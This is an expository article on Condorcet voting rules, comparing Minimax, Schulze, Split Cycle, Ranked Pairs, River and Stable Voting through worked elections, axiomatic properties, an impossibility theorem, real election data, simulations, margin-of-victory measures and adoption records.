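Malanowski's bachelor's thesis, *Conquering the Multiverse* (2024), gives a method for testing whether a candidate w can win River under some tiebreaker. The method first builds a graph of every win that River could add under some tiebreaker. It then grows a tree from w, always adding the strongest arrow from the tree to a candidate outside it. Finally, it runs River with a tiebreaker that puts the tree's arrows ahead of other wins with the same margin. Malanowski proves that w can win under some tiebreaker exactly when w wins this run, so it is enough to check one tiebreaker per candidate.

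In the nine-voter election, the tree for d consists of d→a (3), a→b (1) and b→c (5), and River produces it if a→b comes first among the four tied wins. One possible tree for b consists of b→c, b→d and d→a, and River produces it if b→d comes first. No order produces a tree for a or c, because River always adds d→a and b→c, which are stronger than the tied wins.

Döring, Malanowski and Neubert (2026), in *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method*, find all the winners in a single pass. Their Fused-Universe algorithm goes through the wins from the strongest down and discards a win only if it can tell that River would skip it under every tiebreaker. It labels each remaining arrow by what could keep it out of the tree:

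- Nothing could, so River adds the arrow under every tiebreaker.
- An equally strong arrow into the same candidate could take its place. If x and z each beat y by 10, and neither arrow can close a cycle, River adds one or the other. So y loses under every tiebreaker, although neither arrow is certain.
- The arrow could close a cycle, depending on which other wins River adds first. In that case, the candidate it points to might escape.

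(A fourth label covers an arrow that River adds only if a stronger arrow into the same candidate drops out because of a cycle.) The winners are the candidates with no incoming arrows in the final graph and those whose incoming arrows all have the third label.

In the nine-voter election, b→c and d→a get the first label, which rules out c and a. The algorithm discards a→c because c already has a stronger incoming arrow. The other three wins, a→b, b→d and c→d, get the third label because each is among the weakest wins in a cycle such as d→a→b→d. They are the only arrows into b and d, so b and d are the winners. Growing a tree from each winner, as in the thesis, gives the return paths that show why it is immune.

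This is possible because River has an extra reason for skipping wins. Once y is certain to have an incoming arrow, every weaker win against y is irrelevant. Under Ranked Pairs, those weaker wins can still enter the graph and close cycles elsewhere, so the consequences of each tiebreaking choice keep growing.

The extra condition also speeds up River with a fixed tiebreaker. Malanowski reduces the running time from m⁴ for a direct implementation to m² log m, most of which is spent sorting the wins. A candidate without an incoming arrow is the root of a tree, so a win against that candidate closes a cycle exactly when the winning candidate is in the same tree. The program can therefore detect cycles by tracking which candidates are in which tree, without searching for paths.

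Döring, Malanowski and Neubert tested their algorithm on artificial elections with 10 to 200 voters and no Condorcet winner. With seven or more candidates, trying every tiebreaker took more than 30 minutes in several cases for both River and Ranked Pairs. The new algorithm took less than a tenth of a second on the same elections. With 20 or more candidates, it was about as fast as the programs they used for Split Cycle and the Schulze method. The speedup matters most in elections with this few voters, because tied margins become rare as the number of voters grows.

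## What happens when candidates or voters are added

People choose a voting rule before they know who will run or vote in later elections. We can therefore also compare rules by how their winners change when a candidate enters, a voter ranks a candidate higher, or more people vote.

| Property | Minimax | Schulze | Split Cycle | Ranked Pairs | River | Stable Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
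| Always elects a Condorcet winner | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Never elects a Condorcet loser | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Independence of clones | no | yes | yes | yes* | yes* | yes† |
| Independence of candidates outside the Smith set | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes† |
| Independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives | yes | no | no | no | yes* | no |
| Immunity to spoilers | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
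| Stability for winners | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Positive and negative involvement | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Ties vanish in large electorates | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

An asterisk means the property needs a suitable tiebreaker when margins are tied. A dagger means it holds when no margins are tied (for clones, ties that the clones themselves create are allowed). Most entries come from Holliday and Pacuit and from Döring and colleagues, and the rest follow from the examples and short arguments below.

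A path between two members of the Smith set, the top group, never passes through a candidate outside it, so removing an outside candidate doesn't change who wins under the path-based rules. Minimax can elect an outside candidate, as it did in the 15-voter election.

### Clones

Tideman proposed *independence of clones* in 1987. Two or more candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Under this criterion, removing one clone must not change which non-clones win or whether any clone wins.

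Suppose a candidate e joins the 21-voter example and every voter ranks e directly below a. Then a and e have the same margin against each of the others. The path b→a→c can now be extended to b→a→e→c, but we can shorten this to b→e→c without weakening it, because b's margin over e equals its margin over a. In general, if a path between two outsiders passes through clones, we can replace the stretch from the first clone to the last with any single clone. The wins into and out of the group keep their margins, and dropping the wins in between cannot weaken the path. Path strengths between outsiders are therefore the same with one clone as with several.

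When a path from an outsider first reaches the group of clones, it can likewise go to any other clone instead. Under both the Schulze method and Split Cycle, an outsider therefore defeats either all the clones or none of them. If no outsider defeats them, at least one clone wins, because the defeats among the clones can't form a cycle.

Clones always create tied margins, since they do equally well against every outsider. Tideman showed that these ties do no harm under Ranked Pairs, but in 1989 he and Zavist found that when there are other ties, adding a clone can change the result if the rule elects everyone who wins under some tiebreaker. They therefore based their tiebreaker on one voter's ballot. Holliday and Pacuit report that Tideman later suggested a way to treat all voters equally, by electing everyone who wins when some voter's ballot is the tiebreaker.

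For Stable Voting, we can argue by induction on the number of candidates that adding clones does not change whether a clone wins or, if none does, which other candidate wins. If we remove a candidate who is not a clone, the claim holds for the smaller election by the induction hypothesis. If we remove one of several clones, the result is the same as before that clone joined. The extra pairs that clones add to the list therefore only support an outcome that would have occurred anyway.

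### Spoilers

Perfect clones are rare. In Florida in 2000, Bush received 537 more votes than Gore, while Nader received 97,488. Gore would probably have won the state if Nader had not run, but the two were not perfect clones, since some voters would surely have put Bush between them if they had ranked all three. Instant runoff is independent of clones, but in Burlington's instant-runoff election, Montroll lost because the Republican ran, even though Montroll beat the Republican head-to-head.

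Holliday and Pacuit propose two conditions for such cases. Suppose that a would win without b in the race, and that a beats b.

- *Immunity to spoilers:* if b enters and doesn't win, a still wins.
- *Stability for winners:* if b enters, a still wins, whether or not b wins too.

The requirement that a beats b is important. Suppose that a beats c by 1, b beats a by 3 and c beats b by 5. Without b, a wins. With b, c is the natural choice because it has the smallest loss. Candidate b changed the result without winning, but a lost to b and so has little reason to object.

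Split Cycle satisfies both conditions. Adding a candidate b doesn't change the margins among the other candidates and can only add return paths, so a candidate who didn't defeat a before still doesn't. The new candidate b can defeat a only if b beats a head-to-head.

Minimax is immune to spoilers. If candidate a is winning and beats a new candidate, the newcomer can't increase a's worst loss or reduce anyone else's, so only the newcomer can overtake a. However, Minimax violates stability for winners. In the 15-voter election, a beats d and would win without d, but Minimax elects d.

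We can extend the same election to show a spoiler under the Schulze method, which elects a among the four candidates. Let e enter, while all 15 voters keep the other four in the same order:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, e, c, d |
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 2 | d, c, e, a, b |
| 1 | d, e, c, a, b |
| 2 | e, b, c, a, d |
| 2 | d, a, b, e, c |
| 2 | c, a, b, d, e |
| 2 | d, e, b, c, a |

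The new candidate e loses to a and b by 1 each and to d by 5, but beats c by 5. Before e entered, d beat nobody and had no path to a. The path d→e→c→a now has margins of 5, 5 and 3, so S(d,a) = 3. Every win against d is by only 1, so S(a,d) is still 1. Path strengths also favor d over b by 3 to 1, and over c and e by 5 to 1. The Schulze method therefore elects d, who was the Condorcet loser until e joined. Under Split Cycle, a still wins, because the path a→b→c is at least as strong as c's win over a, but d now wins as well.

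Ranked Pairs, River and Stable Voting protect a candidate in that position only some of the time, as a smaller election shows. Suppose that r beats q by 7, q beats p by 5, and p beats r by 3. All three rules elect r, who has the smallest loss. Now n enters, beating q by 11 but losing to p by 9 and to r by 1. Ranked Pairs and River both add n→q and p→n, skip q→p because it would close a cycle, and then add p→r. Both rules now elect p, so n has spoiled the election for r.

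Stable Voting also elects p. Under this rule, a candidate has a claim to win if they beat another candidate and would win without that candidate in the election. Both p and r have such a claim, since r beats n and would win without n, and p beats r and would win without r. The rule elects p because p beats r by 3, while r beats n by only 1. This is a reasonable way to choose between the two claims, but r still loses because n is running, even though r beats n.

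### Candidates whom everyone ranks below another

If every voter ranks y above x, then y *Pareto-dominates* x. None of the six rules elects x in this case. A stronger condition, *independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives*, which Fishburn studied in 1973, requires that removing x doesn't change the winners. Döring and colleagues point out that such a candidate is easy to create by copying an existing one and making the copy worse in every respect.

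In the 21-voter example, where e entered directly below a on every ballot, Ranked Pairs still elects a. The result changes if the two voters who rank b, a, d, c place e below d instead, voting b, a, d, e, c. All 21 voters still prefer a to e, but a and e are no longer clones. Now d beats e by 5 instead of 1, and e beats c by 7. Ranked Pairs therefore locks in d→e→c before it reaches c→d, which has a margin of 3. It skips c→d, later adds d→a, and elects d. Supporters of d could cause this by nominating an inferior version of a.

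Under Split Cycle, removing a candidate whom every voter ranks below another can also change who wins. In an example by Döring and colleagues, every voter prefers b to a, and c loses only to d. That loss is the weakest link in the cycle c→a→d→c, so Split Cycle discards it and c is undefeated. If a withdraws, the cycle disappears and d defeats c. They give further counterexamples for the Schulze method and Stable Voting. None of their examples relies on tied margins or more than five candidates.

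River satisfies the condition, and the proof for elections without tied margins is short. If every voter prefers y to x, then y→x has the largest possible margin, so River adds it first. Consider any win of x against a third candidate z. Whoever ranks x above z also ranks y above z, so y beats z by more and River considers y→z earlier. There are two possibilities:

- If River adds y→z, or skips it because z already has an incoming arrow, it skips x→z too.
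- If River skips y→z because a chain leads from z to y, then z can also reach x through y→x, so x→z would close a cycle.

Either way, x never gets an outgoing arrow, and removing x leaves the rest of the tree intact.

When the margins are tied, the tiebreaker has to put y→z ahead of x→z. An order taken from one voter's ballot does this because that voter also ranks y above x, but a fixed alphabetical order may not.

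Minimax satisfies the condition for a similar reason. Candidate x never beats any third candidate by more than y does, so adding x doesn't change anyone else's worst loss. Döring and colleagues also prove a stronger result for River. Instead of unanimity, it requires that y does at least as well as x against everyone else and that y's win over x is at least as large as any of x's other wins or losses.

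### Moving a winner up

A rule is *monotonic* if a winner still wins after some voters move that candidate up and leave the others in the same order. The Schulze method and Split Cycle are monotonic because moving x up strengthens x's wins and weakens x's losses, while all other contests stay the same. A path from x to y never uses a loss of x, so S(x,y) can't fall, and a path from y to x must end with a loss of x, so S(y,x) can't rise.

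Stable Voting isn't monotonic, even without tied margins. Its winner depends on who wins several smaller elections. Moving x up can change the winner of one of those elections to a third candidate, whose pair may come before x's on the list.

### Adding voters who rank the winner first

Under positive involvement, adding a voter who ranks a winner first can't make that winner lose. Its counterpart, *negative involvement*, requires that a loser still loses after we add a voter who ranks that candidate last.

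The Schulze method satisfies neither, as an election with 19 voters shows:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | w, y, z, x |
| 4 | x, y, w, z |
| 4 | z, y, x, w |
| 3 | x, w, z, y |
| 2 | z, x, w, y |

Suppose that two more voters arrive and both vote x, y, w, z. The margins change as follows:

| Contest | 19 voters | With two more |
|---|---|---|
| x and w | x→w 7 | x→w 9 |
| w and z | w→z 7 | w→z 9 |
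| z and x | z→x 5 | z→x 3 |
| w and y | w→y 3 | w→y 1 |
| y and z | y→z 1 | y→z 3 |
| x and y | y→x 1 | x→y 1 |

At first, x is ahead of y, because x→w→y has strength 3 and no path from y to x has a strength above 1. Candidate x is also ahead of w and z, by 7 to 5 each time, and wins. Then the two voters, who both rank x first, join. Their ballots turn x's head-to-head loss to y into a win, but x's strongest path to y now has strength 1, while y→z→x has strength 3. As a result, y defeats x and becomes the only winner.

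The new ballots strengthened y's path by increasing y's margin over z, and weakened x's path by reducing w's margin over y. Neither contest involves x, so ranking x first does not prevent these changes. Each new ballot can shift the gap between the two path strengths against x by as much as 2.

Under Split Cycle, only a candidate who beats x head-to-head can defeat x. Each added ballot with x at the top reduces every loss of x by exactly 1 and the strength of any return path by at most 1, so a return path that was strong enough to offset a loss still is. In this example, x still wins, but y now wins too.

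Ding and colleagues prove that positive and negative involvement are equivalent for any rule under which a ballot and its reverse cancel out. In this example, adding two more voters who rank z, w, y, x would restore the original margins and make the Schulze method elect x again, even though both voters rank x last.

Holliday and Pacuit object mainly because the rule responds in the wrong direction to clear support, not because voters might gain by staying home. They think a failure would be a flaw even if everyone always voted sincerely. They don't defend the stronger *participation* criterion, under which adding voters who prefer x to y must never change the winner from x to y. Those voters may rank a dangerous rival of x above x, and rank y above the one candidate who was keeping y from winning. In one of their examples, two such voters give y exactly the position in the margin graph that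 x had before, so a rule that ignores names has to switch from x to y. A defender of the Schulze method can argue similarly here, since the two voters who ranked x first also preferred y to both w and z.

### Resolvability

*Resolvability* limits how often a rule produces ties. Tideman's version requires that, if several candidates tie, adding a single ballot can make any one of them the only winner. The other version requires the share of elections with several winners to tend to zero as the number of voters grows.

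The Schulze method and Ranked Pairs satisfy both versions. Minimax does too, but the single-ballot version may require a ballot that ranks some candidates equally. River and Stable Voting can have several winners only when some margins are tied.

Split Cycle fails both versions. In the 21-voter example, it ties a and d. The tie remains if we replace each voter with ten copies, and a single ballot then can't break it because it can't change the order of the wins. Harrison-Trainor proved in 2020 that, for every possible order of wins, the share of elections with that order does not shrink to zero as the electorate grows, so such ties also persist in large electorates.

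Any rule that satisfies stability for winners and elects the candidate with the smallest loss in a three-candidate cycle has the same difficulty. In the election with p, q, r and n, r would win if n were removed, and r beats n, so r must win. p would win if r were removed, and p beats r, so p must win too. Holliday and Pacuit use this kind of election to prove that any such rule fails both versions of resolvability once there are four candidates.

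They see no reason why one ballot should always be enough to break a tie, and propose *rejectability* instead. This condition requires that if x is one of several winners, it is possible to add voters who make x the only winner without reversing any win or reducing any margin. Split Cycle satisfies it, but may need many extra voters.

### An impossibility theorem

Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proved that no voting rule has all four of these properties:

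- A Condorcet winner is always the only winner.
- A Condorcet loser never wins.
- The rule satisfies positive involvement.
- The rule satisfies the single-ballot version of resolvability.

The proof uses a result that goes back to Moulin and Pérez. A candidate x is *defensible* if every candidate y who beats x loses to someone by at least as much as y beats x. If any two different margins are more than 1 apart, a rule that satisfies positive involvement and always elects Condorcet winners can elect only defensible candidates.

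To see why, suppose that x wins but y beats x by more than k, the margin of y's worst loss. Add k + 1 voters who rank x first and y second. They turn all of y's losses into wins but are too few to reverse y's win over x. Candidate y is now the Condorcet winner and must win alone, but positive involvement requires x to keep winning.

Holliday then starts with 219 voters: 69 rank d, a, c, e, b; 64 rank e, b, a, c, d; 46 rank b, c, a, e, d; 20 rank c, d, e, b, a; 18 rank d, b, a, c, e; and 2 rank e, d, c, b, a. Voters join and leave in four steps. The right-hand columns show the winners under the six rules.

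| Stage | Change | Minimax | Schulze | Split Cycle | Ranked Pairs, River, Stable Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | d | a | a | a |
| 2 | 26 join: a, d, b, e, c | d | a | a | a |
| 3 | 7 leave: d, a, c, e, b | d | b | b | b |
| 4 | 23 join: b, d, e, a, c | d | d | b and d | b |
| 5 | 7 leave: d, b, a, c, e | d | d | d | d |

A rule with all four properties would have to behave as follows.

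1. At stage 1, only a and d are defensible, and d is the Condorcet loser. So a wins alone.
2. The 26 new voters rank a first, so a still wins. If a now ties with someone, one extra ballot makes a the only winner.
3. If d won at stage 3, d would also have won at stage 2, which has seven more voters who rank d first. But a won alone there, so d can't win at stage 3. Only b and d are defensible, so b wins alone.
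4. The 23 new voters rank b first, so b still wins. Again, one extra ballot makes b the only winner if necessary.
5. If d won at stage 5, d would also have won at stage 4, by the same reasoning as before. So d can't win. But d is now the only defensible candidate, so nobody can win.

The one or two extra ballots stay in the count, but they don't affect which candidates are defensible, because unequal margins differ by at least 4 at stage 3 and at least 6 at stage 5.

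Each of the six rules violates some step of this argument. Minimax elects the Condorcet loser at stage 1. The Schulze method switches its winner from b to d at stage 4, when 23 voters who rank b first join. Under Ranked Pairs, River and Stable Voting, d wins at stage 5 but loses at stage 4, even though seven more voters rank d first at stage 4. Under Split Cycle, b and d tie at stage 4, and no single ballot can break the tie.

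The theorem requires the rule to work for every set of ballots with five candidates. It doesn't assume that the rule depends only on margins, or that it treats all voters or all candidates equally. An earlier theorem by Holliday (2024) needed only four candidates but assumed that the rule uses only the order of the margins. Whether four candidates are enough without that assumption is still open. With two or three candidates, Minimax has all four properties.

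Holliday shows that the theorem still holds if we weaken resolvability so that breaking a tie may take up to n added ballots, for any fixed n, because we can replace every voter in the proof with n copies. If the number of added ballots may grow with the electorate, a rule with the other three properties would have to allow more than one for every 231 voters. The theorem also holds with negative involvement in place of positive involvement, and with independence of clones in place of the Condorcet loser criterion.

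### Which property to give up

The Borda count fails the *Condorcet winner criterion* but has the other three properties. Its supporters can argue that a candidate's position on every ballot matters as well as the head-to-head results. But in the five-voter election discussed earlier, the Borda count, like total flow, elects b over the Condorcet winner a, although a majority ranks a first. Such results can also reduce public support for a rule. Burlington repealed instant runoff after the election in which Montroll lost.

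Of the theorem's four properties, minimax violates only the *Condorcet loser criterion*. One defense of minimax is that any Condorcet loser it elects has lost every contest by less than each rival's worst loss. Giving up this criterion is less attractive in the version of the theorem with clones, because a rule that keeps the other three properties must also give up independence of clones.

If we give up *positive involvement*, we can use the Schulze method, Ranked Pairs, River or Stable Voting, which rarely leave a tie in large elections. One argument for doing so is that a ballot contains more than a first preference, and that voters can seldom know in advance that their support will backfire. I find the stage 4 result hard to defend on these grounds, because the 23 new voters all prefer b to d, yet their arrival changes the Schulze winner from b to d.

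Split Cycle does not satisfy *resolvability*, but its defenders prefer a tie to eliminating a candidate for a bad reason. If a lottery settles the tie, though, Split Cycle has a similar but milder problem. At stage 3, b is certain to win. After 23 voters who rank b first join, b and d tie, and b has only an even chance. Holliday shows that for any rule satisfying positive involvement and both Condorcet criteria, there is some election in which a candidate who was certain to win loses that certainty when one more voter joins and ranks that candidate first.

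## How often the rules disagree and how secure a result is

All six rules elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so they can disagree only when there is none. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Elections | With a Condorcet winner | Average candidates | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public offices | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
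| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |
| CIVS online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) | 9 | 33 |

The CIVS averages cover only the polls with a Condorcet winner. Of the 1,936 elections in the first three rows, 16 (about one in 120) had no Condorcet winner.

Some of these cases are ties rather than cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports the two separately for a broad collection that includes motor races and rankings of cities. A Condorcet winner exists in 86% of the elections, and in another 8% some candidate ties at least once but never loses. In the remaining 6% or so, every candidate loses to another, so there must be a majority cycle. These shares vary greatly by subject. Only 37% of the city rankings have a Condorcet winner, and in about 35% every city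 loses to another.

Replacing instant runoff with one of the six rules would also change few results. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that instant runoff almost always elected the Condorcet winner in American political elections.

### The Oakland cycle

In November 2022, voters in District 4 of Oakland, California, chose a school board member from three candidates. Nick Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557 votes, Mike Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) calls this the first documented election without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank every candidate. The Minneapolis election of 2021 had a cycle too, but voters there could not rank all five candidates, and the cycle might have disappeared if they could have.

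With margins as the measure of strength, all six rules elect Hutchinson:

| Rule | Why Hutchinson wins |
|---|---|
| Minimax | His worst loss is 46, against 299 for Resnick and 557 for Manigo |
| Split Cycle | It discards Manigo's win over him, the weakest in the cycle |
| Schulze | His strongest path to each rival has strength 299, and theirs to him have strength 46 |
| Ranked Pairs and River | Both add the wins by 557 and 299, then skip the win by 46 because it would close the cycle |
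| Stable Voting | He is the only Split Cycle winner |

Instant runoff elected Hutchinson too, although the county first declared Resnick the winner because of an error in its counting procedure. Resnick had the most first preferences, so plurality voting would have elected him.

Without Resnick in the race, Manigo would have beaten Hutchinson. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* counts this as a spoiler effect, and one occurs in every election without a Condorcet winner. Holliday and Pacuit's narrower condition doesn't apply to Manigo, because she lost to Resnick by the largest of the three pairwise margins.

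### The measure of strength changed more winners than the rule

Todd and Volić also list the winners under Minimax, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method in the 16 elections without a Condorcet winner. Two of these end in a tie under Minimax. In the other 14, all three rules elect the same candidate.

However, some of the winners they list aren't the winners by margin. In Minneapolis, they name Robin Wonsley Worlobah under all three rules. By their margins, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. Arab has the smallest loss, so she should win under all three. Worlobah wins when defeats are measured by winning votes, as the earlier comparison showed, and so does Flanagan in Govan.

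A third case is the West Garioch ward of Aberdeenshire in 2022. Moray Grant, Hazel Smith and Sam Payne beat everyone else and formed a cycle among themselves, in which Grant lost by 9 votes, Smith by 14 and Payne by 70. Grant wins if strength is measured by margins, but the table lists Payne as the winner, presumably because it again uses winning votes. The measure of strength therefore seems to have changed the winner in at least three of these 14 elections, while the choice among the three rules changed none.

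This affects how we should read Todd and Volić's main comparison. Their own rule, BallotRank, applies a version of Google's PageRank algorithm to the margins. They report that it chose the consensus winner in only six of the 16 elections, and explain the difference by the extra information it uses. But in Minneapolis, Govan and West Garioch, BallotRank (without its optional damping) elects the same candidate as the standard rules do with margins.

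### Simulated elections

Real elections without a Condorcet winner are too rare for researchers to learn much from them about how the rules differ, so they also generate artificial ones. Wright (2009), in *Objective Measures of Preferential Ballot Voting Systems*, compared eleven voting rules. According to Schulze, the Schulze method and Minimax chose the same winner in almost 99% of cases in Wright's random simulations.

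Schulze's own calculations give lower figures for small numbers of candidates. He tested a million elections for each number of candidates from 4 to 200 and counted how often each pair of rules agreed:

| Candidates | Schulze and Minimax | Schulze and Ranked Pairs | Schulze and River | Ranked Pairs and River |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 58.2% | 66.5% | 70.8% |
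| 50 | 98.4% | 19.8% | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| 200 | 99.6% | 7.3% | 16.2% | 8.0% |

The Schulze method and Minimax agree least often with eight candidates, when they pick the same winner 91.8% of the time. As more candidates are added, their agreement rises toward 100%, while every other pair of rules agrees less and less often. Schulze uses this to justify his method, since it nearly always elects the candidate whose worst loss is smallest and still avoids Minimax's failures.

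I find this argument only partly convincing. The two rules differ only when Schulze's method favors a group over the best single candidate. Elections generated without parties or near-copies will contain few such groups, so they may understate how often the rules differ in practice.

### How many winners Split Cycle leaves

Holliday and Pacuit ran simulations to find out how often Split Cycle and the Schulze method leave more than one winner. They used 5, 7, 10, 20 or 30 candidates and between 5 and 5,001 voters, always an odd number, and generated 10,000 elections for each combination. They repeated this with three models of how people vote:

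- *Impartial culture.* Each voter picks a ranking at random, and all rankings are equally likely.
- *Mallows.* There is one reference ranking, and a ballot becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the opposite order. Holliday and Pacuit set the dispersion to 0.8, which means that each such pair multiplies the ballot's probability by 0.8.
- *Mallows with two references.* The two reference rankings are opposites, and each voter has an equal chance of belonging to either camp.

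Under impartial culture with 10 candidates and 5,001 voters, about 50% of elections had no Condorcet winner. Split Cycle selected more than one winner in about 20% of all elections, and the Schulze method did so in about 2%. Split Cycle therefore selected a single winner in about 60% of the elections without a Condorcet winner. Its ties usually involved very few candidates, and in a separate test with five to seven candidates, nearly all the ties were between two.

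The rules disagree much less often when there are fewer candidates. Holliday and Pacuit estimate that the rules disagree in only about 1% of elections with seven candidates and up to a few thousand voters.

Under the Mallows model with one reference ranking, the difference disappears in large elections. Every simulated election with 501 or more voters had a Condorcet winner. This is because each voter ranks two candidates who are adjacent in the reference ranking in that same order with probability 5/9. Among 501 voters, the higher candidate therefore wins by about 56 votes on average, while chance typically moves the margin by about 22. Candidates further apart have larger expected margins. Under impartial culture, chance moves the margins by the same amount, but the expected margin is zero, so chance alone decides every contest.

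Simulations can show that a disagreement is possible, how it depends on the number of candidates, and which rule is more decisive under the same conditions. They can't be used to predict how often the rules will disagree in real elections, because the simulated rate ranges from one in five to zero depending on the model. Holliday and Pacuit call impartial culture a worst case for ties and expect fewer in practice. They also compared Split Cycle and the Schulze method on 315 sets of real rankings from the PrefLib database, with 3 to 242 candidates and 4 to 14,081 voters, and found that the two rules chose the same winners in all 315.

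### The price of fewer ties

Holliday and Pacuit also checked for violations of stability for winners in the simulated elections where the Schulze method had fewer winners than Split Cycle. A violation occurs when a candidate loses only because a rival whom that candidate beats head-to-head is running.

With 7 candidates, between 9 and 1,001 voters and impartial culture, more than 50% of these elections contained a violation. With 101 voters and the one-reference Mallows model, the share was close to 100%. Ranked Pairs was tested on fewer combinations because computing all its winners takes a long time. Among elections with 6 or 7 candidates and 55 or 101 voters in which Ranked Pairs had fewer winners than Split Cycle, about 85% contained a violation under impartial culture and 90–100% did under the Mallows model.

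These figures support their objection to the extra decisiveness of both rules, but the percentages cover only elections where the rules differ from Split Cycle. Under the Mallows model, the Schulze method and Split Cycle almost never differ.

Some violations are also unavoidable for a rule that nearly always elects a single winner, as the earlier election with p, q, r and n showed.

Holliday and Pacuit argue, without relying on frequencies, that a guarantee is worth having because nobody knows which model describes future elections. They also point out that improbable failures do happen, as in Burlington.

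### Measuring how close a result is

In a two-candidate election, the margin shows how close the result was. With more candidates, a narrow head-to-head win can decide the election while a large one matters little. Döring and Peters (2024), in *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions*, therefore measure how much the head-to-head counts would have to change to alter the result.

Reversing one voter's comparison of two candidates changes the margin between them by 2, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. A winner's *margin of victory* is the smallest number of these reversals that would make that candidate lose. For a losing candidate, it is the smallest number that would make that candidate win, written with a minus sign.

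These are the values under Split Cycle in the 21-voter example, where a and d win:

| Candidate | Margin of victory | One way to change the result |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | Raise b's margin over a from 5 to 9 |
| d | 2 | Raise c's margin over d from 3 to 7 |
| c | −1 | Lower a's margin over c from 7 to 5 |
| b | −9 | Lower d's margin over b from 17 to 3, and c's from 9 to 5 |

A single voter can change the set of winners. If one of the eight voters who rank a, c, d, b puts c above a, then a's margin over c falls to 5. The return path c→b→a also has a strength of 5, so c joins a and d as a winner. A single voter can also change the Schulze result. If one voter who ranks b immediately above a swaps them, the strongest paths between a and d both have strength 3, and the two candidates tie.

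Döring and Peters suggest recounting when the margin of victory is close to zero, because a small error or a little manipulation could have changed the result. They also suggest using the margin to rank candidates who tie under a rule such as Split Cycle, although here a and d have the same margin. A candidate with more wins doesn't necessarily have a larger margin of victory.

### Computing the margin of victory

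For a Split Cycle winner, Döring and Peters prove that a computer can find the margin of victory in polynomial time. One way to see why is to consider each rival separately. For a rival y to defeat a winner x, y's margin over x must exceed the strength of every path from x to y. We can choose a threshold t and ask for the cheapest changes that achieve two things:

1. Raise y's margin over x above t, if it isn't already.
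2. Weaken enough wins to leave no path from x to y stronger than t.

The second task is a minimum-cut problem like the one for total flow. We count the reversals needed to bring each win stronger than t down to t or below, then find the set of wins that blocks every path from x to y with the fewest reversals in total. Repeating this for every rival and every useful threshold gives the answer.

With the threshold t = 5 in the 21-voter example, raising b's margin over a from 5 to 7 takes one reversal. The only path from a to b stronger than 5 is a→c→b, and lowering a's margin over c from 7 to 5 takes one more. The total is 2, and no other threshold or rival gives a smaller total.

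Döring and Peters prove that the problem is NP-complete for a losing candidate. A single defeat is enough to make a winner lose, but a loser wins only if all of its defeats are canceled together. Strengthening one win can improve several return paths, so treating the defeats separately may not give an optimal solution. In the example, b has only two defeats, so we can still work out the answer by hand.

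### Comparisons and voters

In Oakland, Hutchinson's margin of victory under Split Cycle is 127. His path to Manigo has a strength of 299, and Manigo beats him by 46. If 127 voters who ranked him above Resnick had reversed those two, his margin over Resnick would have fallen to 45, and Resnick would have won the election. After 126 such changes, the margin would have been 47, and Hutchinson would still have won.

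Fewer than 126 voters could still have changed the result, because a voter who moved Hutchinson from first place to last would reverse two comparisons, one with each rival. If 64 voters had done this, his margin over Resnick would have fallen to 171 and Manigo's margin over him would have risen to 174, again electing Resnick. Döring and Peters allow each comparison to change independently, even if a voter's preferences would then become circular, so their number is not always the number of voters needed to change the result.

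In Minneapolis, Arab's margin of victory is only 30 in a ward where roughly 10,000 people voted. But measuring defeats by winning votes instead of margins makes Worlobah the winner with the same ballots, and the margin of victory doesn't account for uncertainty about which measure to use.

### Who uses these rules

In October 2026, Schulze counted more than 200 organizations that use the Schulze method, with over 4 million members in total. He says it has more users than all other single-winner rules that always elect a Condorcet winner combined. His list includes software projects such as Debian, Gentoo and Kubernetes, several Pirate Parties, Podemos in Spain, the Five Star Movement in Italy, and ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses. Debian adopted the method in June 2003 by 144 votes to 16, and its constitution sets out the procedure described earlier.

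The total counts the members of each organization, not the people who have voted with the method, so it is weaker evidence of actual voting than it seems. Many of the Swedish organizations are on the list because they use VoteIT, a decision tool that includes the method. The entry for the Wikimedia Foundation lists board elections in 2008, 2009 and 2011, but none after that.

Governments have rarely adopted such rules. Holliday and Pacuit wrote in 2021 that no government elections used a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. The closest case on Schulze's list is Silla, a Spanish town of about 20,000 people, which adopted his method for referendums in 2016.
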